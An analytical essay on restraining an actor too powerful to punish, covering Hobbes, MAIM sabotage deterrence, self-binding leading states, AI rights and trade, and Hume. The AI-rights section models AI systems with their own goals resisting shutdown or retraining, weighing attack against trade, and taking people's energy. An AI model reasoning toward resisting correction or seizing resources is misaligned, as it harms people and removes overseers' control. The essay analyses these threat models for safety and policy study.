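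## What could restrain an actor that others cannot punish

Slow progress in AI would give states more time to adjust to a rival's lead, but one actor could still become too powerful for the others to punish. Strategies that rely on retaliation, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, would then give it no reason to keep its word. Philosophers, political scientists and lawyers have proposed other restraints. Some could still work after one actor became fully dominant, while others could only delay that outcome.

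### Punishment by everyone at once

In chapter 15 of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), a character called the Foole argues that it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever one gains by it. Hobbes had to take this argument seriously because, as *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head* notes, the Foole starts from Hobbes's own principle of self-interest.

Hobbes replies that where there is no common power, nobody is strong enough to stay safe alone, so everyone needs confederates. A man who openly says it is reasonable to deceive those who help him can join or stay in a confederacy only if its members misjudge him, and he cannot reasonably count on their mistakes. Hobbes therefore considers breaking his word a bad decision even if he happens to gain from it by luck.

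The penalty here is exclusion by everyone, which can be much heavier than retaliation by the victim alone. Suppose A deals with ten states and can gain 2 points by cheating any of them. Continued cooperation is worth 0.2 points a round to A with each of nine small states, and 2 points a round with the one large state. At δ = 0.9, A loses only 1.8 points if one small partner stops cooperating for ever, so A would cheat it. If all ten stop, A loses 34.2 points, more than the 20 it could gain by cheating them all. The large state therefore protects the small ones, if it is willing to stop dealing with A over a wrong done to another state.

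If all ten states were small, joint punishment would deter less. A would lose 18 points if they all left, enough to deter it from cheating one of them but not from cheating all ten at once. If A loses nothing when any one partner leaves, it would not be hurt by all of them leaving together. The traders in the law merchant model could discipline a cheat by shutting him out only because he needed someone to trade with.

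Hobbes's reply to the Foole also depends on rough equality. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he says that the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. He later concludes that someone with irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule everyone else. He never meant his reply to restrain a person that powerful.

An actor that dominates its rivals may still care about its reputation with others it depends on. If a government cheats every foreign partner, its own generals may doubt its promises to them. Replacing the generals with AI systems would remove that check. An actor may also misjudge its own strength, as German leaders did in 1914, and that risk is a reason to keep allies. Joint punishment therefore restrains a strong actor only while it needs others or suspects that it might.

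### Threats made before the lead is decisive

Rivals who could not punish a dominant actor might try to stop it from becoming dominant. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang developed this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks), and they hope such threats would persuade all sides to hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

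Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of action before the rival is able to attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that sabotage is feasible because the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is also lax. The paper's main target for deterrence is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors. States would begin with mild sabotage and escalate if the rival continued.

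Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the forecast into three claims and gives a rough probability for each:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

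Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as proposed. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but a plan that depends on three fairly likely steps can still be unlikely to work.

Several critics doubt that a state would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to monitor reliably than the proposal suggests. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrived. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that a nuclear attack crosses an unmistakable line, whereas a country could approach superintelligence by adding a little computing power at a time.

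Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can also deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair point about vague lines, but it does less to address the worry about detection, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a company could begin autonomous research without any outward sign.

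Timing is a related difficulty. David Abecassis, one of the critics, argues that autonomous research could lead to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If that is wrong, the two would draw the red line earlier and rely on inspections to monitor it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the current proposal does not meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clear red line and a credible threat.

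Sabotage could also start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that racing for superintelligence creates this danger whether or not anyone adopts their proposal, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. They are probably right that a frightened state might attack even without the proposal, as in Fearon's account of shifting power. But a government that had prepared to carry out sabotage and said so might also act on a false alarm.

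The threat of sabotage may also be too weak. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues object that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged. Suppose dominance is worth 100 points, the project costs 5, and rivals would stop nine such projects in ten. Racing is then worth 5 points on average, while holding back is worth nothing, so the state races. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would also have to spend heavily on protecting the project. In this example, spending another 6 points on protection would make racing worse than holding back, unless it raised the chance of success from 10% to 20%.

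MAIM cannot restrain an actor that is already dominant, and its defenders do not claim that it can. They hope it will hold for some years, until states have a more secure arrangement. *Against racing to AGI* argues that it is implausible that deterrence would do more than slow AI progress. MAIM also requires the leader to remain vulnerable. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should build data centres in remote places and not give them the highest level of cybersecurity. A government that thought it was about to win would have good reason to do the opposite.

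Other analysts would reduce what the leader could achieve rather than threaten its data centres. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. In the earlier model of a decisive attack, resilience lowers q, the chance that the victim could never respond. Delaney thinks that even a superintelligent system might fail to disable all of a rival's nuclear arsenal, which could leave dozens of warheads. Resilience does not depend on detecting the critical moment, but it works by preventing full dominance, so it does not help once the defences have failed.

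### Leading states that bind themselves

Strong states have sometimes accepted limits that no one could have forced on them. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry studied the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A state that comes out of such a war far ahead can dominate the others, leave them to themselves, or build institutions that restrict its own power as well as theirs. Ikenberry argues that the last option can benefit the leading state. It gives up some immediate gains, and in return weaker states consent to its leadership, so it spends less on coercion and may keep a favourable order after its lead has shrunk. Democracies can make this bargain more easily because outsiders can see how they reach decisions.

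The bargain depends on how long the leader expects to stay ahead. Suppose it gets 4 points a round by dictating terms and 3 by binding itself. After its lead ends, it gets 1 point a round if it dictated terms, but still gets 3 if it bound itself, because the institutions survive. With future payoffs discounted by a factor of 0.9 a round, the totals are as follows.

| Chance that the lead ends after each round | Average length of the lead | Value of dictating terms | Value of self-binding |
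|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 rounds | 25.8 | 30 |
| 5.6% | 18 rounds | 30 | 30 |
| 1% | 100 rounds | 37.5 | 30 |
| 0 | For ever | 40 | 30 |

With these numbers, a leader binds itself if it expects to lead for fewer than 18 rounds. A leader that believed AI had made its lead permanent would not need institutions to protect it later. It might still want them so that it could rely less on coercion, but AI could also make coercion easier.

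*Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) gives a less flattering account of the same history. Its model is a repeated game in which a leading state asks others to contribute to a public good, which benefits every state whether or not it contributes. The leader punishes free riders by halting production of the good for a time. It is hard for a large leader to make this threat credible, because it benefits so much from its own contribution that stopping would hurt it more than losing one small partner.

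In simulations, the leader's size ranged from about a third to half of the other states' combined size. As the leader grew, it demanded around 50% more effort from its partners, and fewer states took part. When most states were small, the contributors' share of the other states' combined size fell from 44% to 32%.

A leader can instead exclude states that do not contribute, at some loss to itself, for example by replacing general trade rules with separate deals. In the model, larger leaders are more inclined to do this, and they build institutions for everyone only when excluding others would hurt them too much. Stone and colleagues think the United States was in this position after 1945, when it needed prosperous allies against the Soviet Union. In the 1930s, when it had no such rival, it preferred bilateral deals.

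The model is mainly about leaders who want others to contribute more, not leaders tempted to break their own promises. It also assumes that every contributor makes the same effort, and Stone and colleagues acknowledge that individual quotas could bring every state in. Their explanation of 1945 still raises a problem for Ikenberry's hope. If the United States restrained itself mainly because it feared the Soviet Union, a state whose lead in AI left it without rivals would not be restrained in the same way.

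Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise made before dominance that would bind the United States afterwards, because the usual international pressure would no longer work. One possibility Delaney mentions is to build the promise into the AI itself, by training American systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a successor without this rule. The rule might outlast dominance, because the United States would need those same systems to break its promise. But other governments would have to be sure that the training had worked and that the systems had no hidden loyalties, and Delaney doubts that the United States would want to restrict itself so tightly.

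A more conventional agreement would limit AI development while rivals could still respond. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest verifying where advanced chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. Delaney thinks the stability of any such agreement would depend crucially on verification, since a state that cannot tell whether its rival is complying has reason to cheat first. In Fearon's enforcement model, verification shortens the time it takes to detect cheating but does not provide the punishment. The United States could not make Russia resume inspections under New START.

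Verified limits on AI were still a proposal in 2026. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described research on verifying such limits as early but promising. The United States and China have announced no agreement that would let either inspect the other's AI development. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check. Even a working inspection system would mainly protect states that acted on a warning before a rival's lead became decisive.

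### Trade between the strong and the weak

A strong actor might keep the peace because it continues to gain from dealing with weaker ones. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies this idea to people and AI systems with goals of their own. Under present law, an AI system is its company's property, and the company would want to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differed from its own, so the system would have reason to resist. The paper models this conflict as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side gets 3,000 points if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

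A contract not to fight would not help, because if one side destroyed the other there might be no court left to hear the case. People could instead promise not to switch the systems off arbitrarily. Suppose this protection transferred to the AI side, in exchange for obedience, 1,500 of the 5,000 points people would get if only they attacked. The AI side would do better than the 1,000 points it could get by fighting, and people would keep 3,500. But if people would get only 3,999 points when only they attacked, no transfer would work. The AI side would need at least 1,000 points, which would leave people with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. Because people would give something up to provide such protections, AI systems would also expect people to withdraw them later.

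Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI system could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. Each exchange would be small enough for a court to enforce and would give each side 3 points. After 1,667 exchanges, each side would have gained more than the 5,000 points it could get by attacking.

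Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed. But an endless series of exchanges is then worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one exchange to the next. This is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of exchanges is enough. The condition is easier to meet if exchanges are frequent: with one a day, a yearly discount factor of about 0.8 is enough. It would be much harder to meet if the AI system expected people to have nothing useful to offer in a few years.

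Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the two sides are in a Stag Hunt even when trade is worth more than attacking. If each thinks the other equally likely to trade or attack, trade is the better choice only when it is worth more than 6,000 points, not 5,000. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting the rights would itself signal that people intend to cooperate.

People could still have something to sell if AI systems were better at every task. Suppose an AI system can repair a server with an hour of computing that would otherwise produce 100 points' worth of its main work. If a person will do the repair for 30 points, the system gains 70 by hiring that person. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it depends on what each side gives up to do a job rather than on who does it better. The system's greater ability can make trade more valuable, because the system then gives up more when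 it spends an hour on repairs.

But comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage that people can live on. If the electricity and land needed to support the worker would be worth 120 points to the AI system, it does better by taking those resources and repairing the server without the worker. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and think people would be safer if chips were the scarce resource, because people do not need chips to survive. If energy were scarce, the system would have reason to seize it and let people starve. They suggest that a very capable system might solve an energy shortage, perhaps by developing fusion power, but it might take the energy people already use in the meantime.

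A dominant actor might also force people to work instead of paying them. The model excludes this by assuming that an attack ends all dealings. Forced labour may be worth less than willing labour, and skilled workers can hide what they know or do the job badly. Salib and Goldstein mention that an automatic system could also make conquest less attractive by destroying resources valuable to AI after a takeover. This would be a form of retaliation, and would work only if the attacker could not disable the system first.

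There is good evidence that trade and peace often go together, at least between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other, and an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In a 1999 review, about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. But in most of these cases each side could still hurt the other, so they are weak evidence about trade with an actor that others cannot punish.

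Trade restrains a stronger actor by giving it something to lose, which adds to the weaker side's ability to retaliate. This restraint could therefore hold despite a very large gap in ability or military strength, but not if the stronger actor could do without the weaker side's goods and work, or easily take them. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI system with unlimited power would gain nothing from cooperation, but they argue that a system would need to be extremely powerful to reach that point. They would also deny AI systems the rights to improve or copy themselves freely, since such rights could bring that point closer.

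### Humanity without justice

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak to resist them or retaliate. He thought the laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but people would not strictly owe them justice. In his view, rules about property exist because they are useful to people of roughly equal strength who have to live together. The creatures could keep their possessions only with people's permission, and only compassion and kindness would restrain people from mistreating them.

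This restraint does not depend on retaliation, so it could persist even when one side is fully dominant, but it may not be strong enough. Hume himself observed that Europeans in the Americas thought themselves so superior that they threw off the restraints of justice, and even of humanity. Salib and Goldstein call people's record of granting rights that require sacrifice out of kindness spotty at best. They point to the large-scale mistreatment of animals on factory farms and to how little many consumers will pay to prevent it. In Morrow's data on the laws of war, civilians, who often cannot retaliate, received the least protection.

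Powerful states have sometimes helped people who could not punish them. After banning its own slave trade in 1807, Britain spent decades suppressing the Atlantic trade, using public money and losing sailors' lives, although the enslaved people could not have punished it for doing nothing. But British reformers needed a Parliament that was open to persuasion, and a later government could have changed the policy, so people who depend on a dominant state's kindness also depend on its future governments.

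An AI system's motives would depend largely on its training, so people might be able to train it to care about them before it became dominant. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated in the last round of Affonso's games, when it had nothing more to gain from its partner. This is slight evidence that a model can cooperate without such an incentive, but it may have done so only because it failed to work out that defection was safe. A system that cooperated only because of that mistake might stop once it understood its position.
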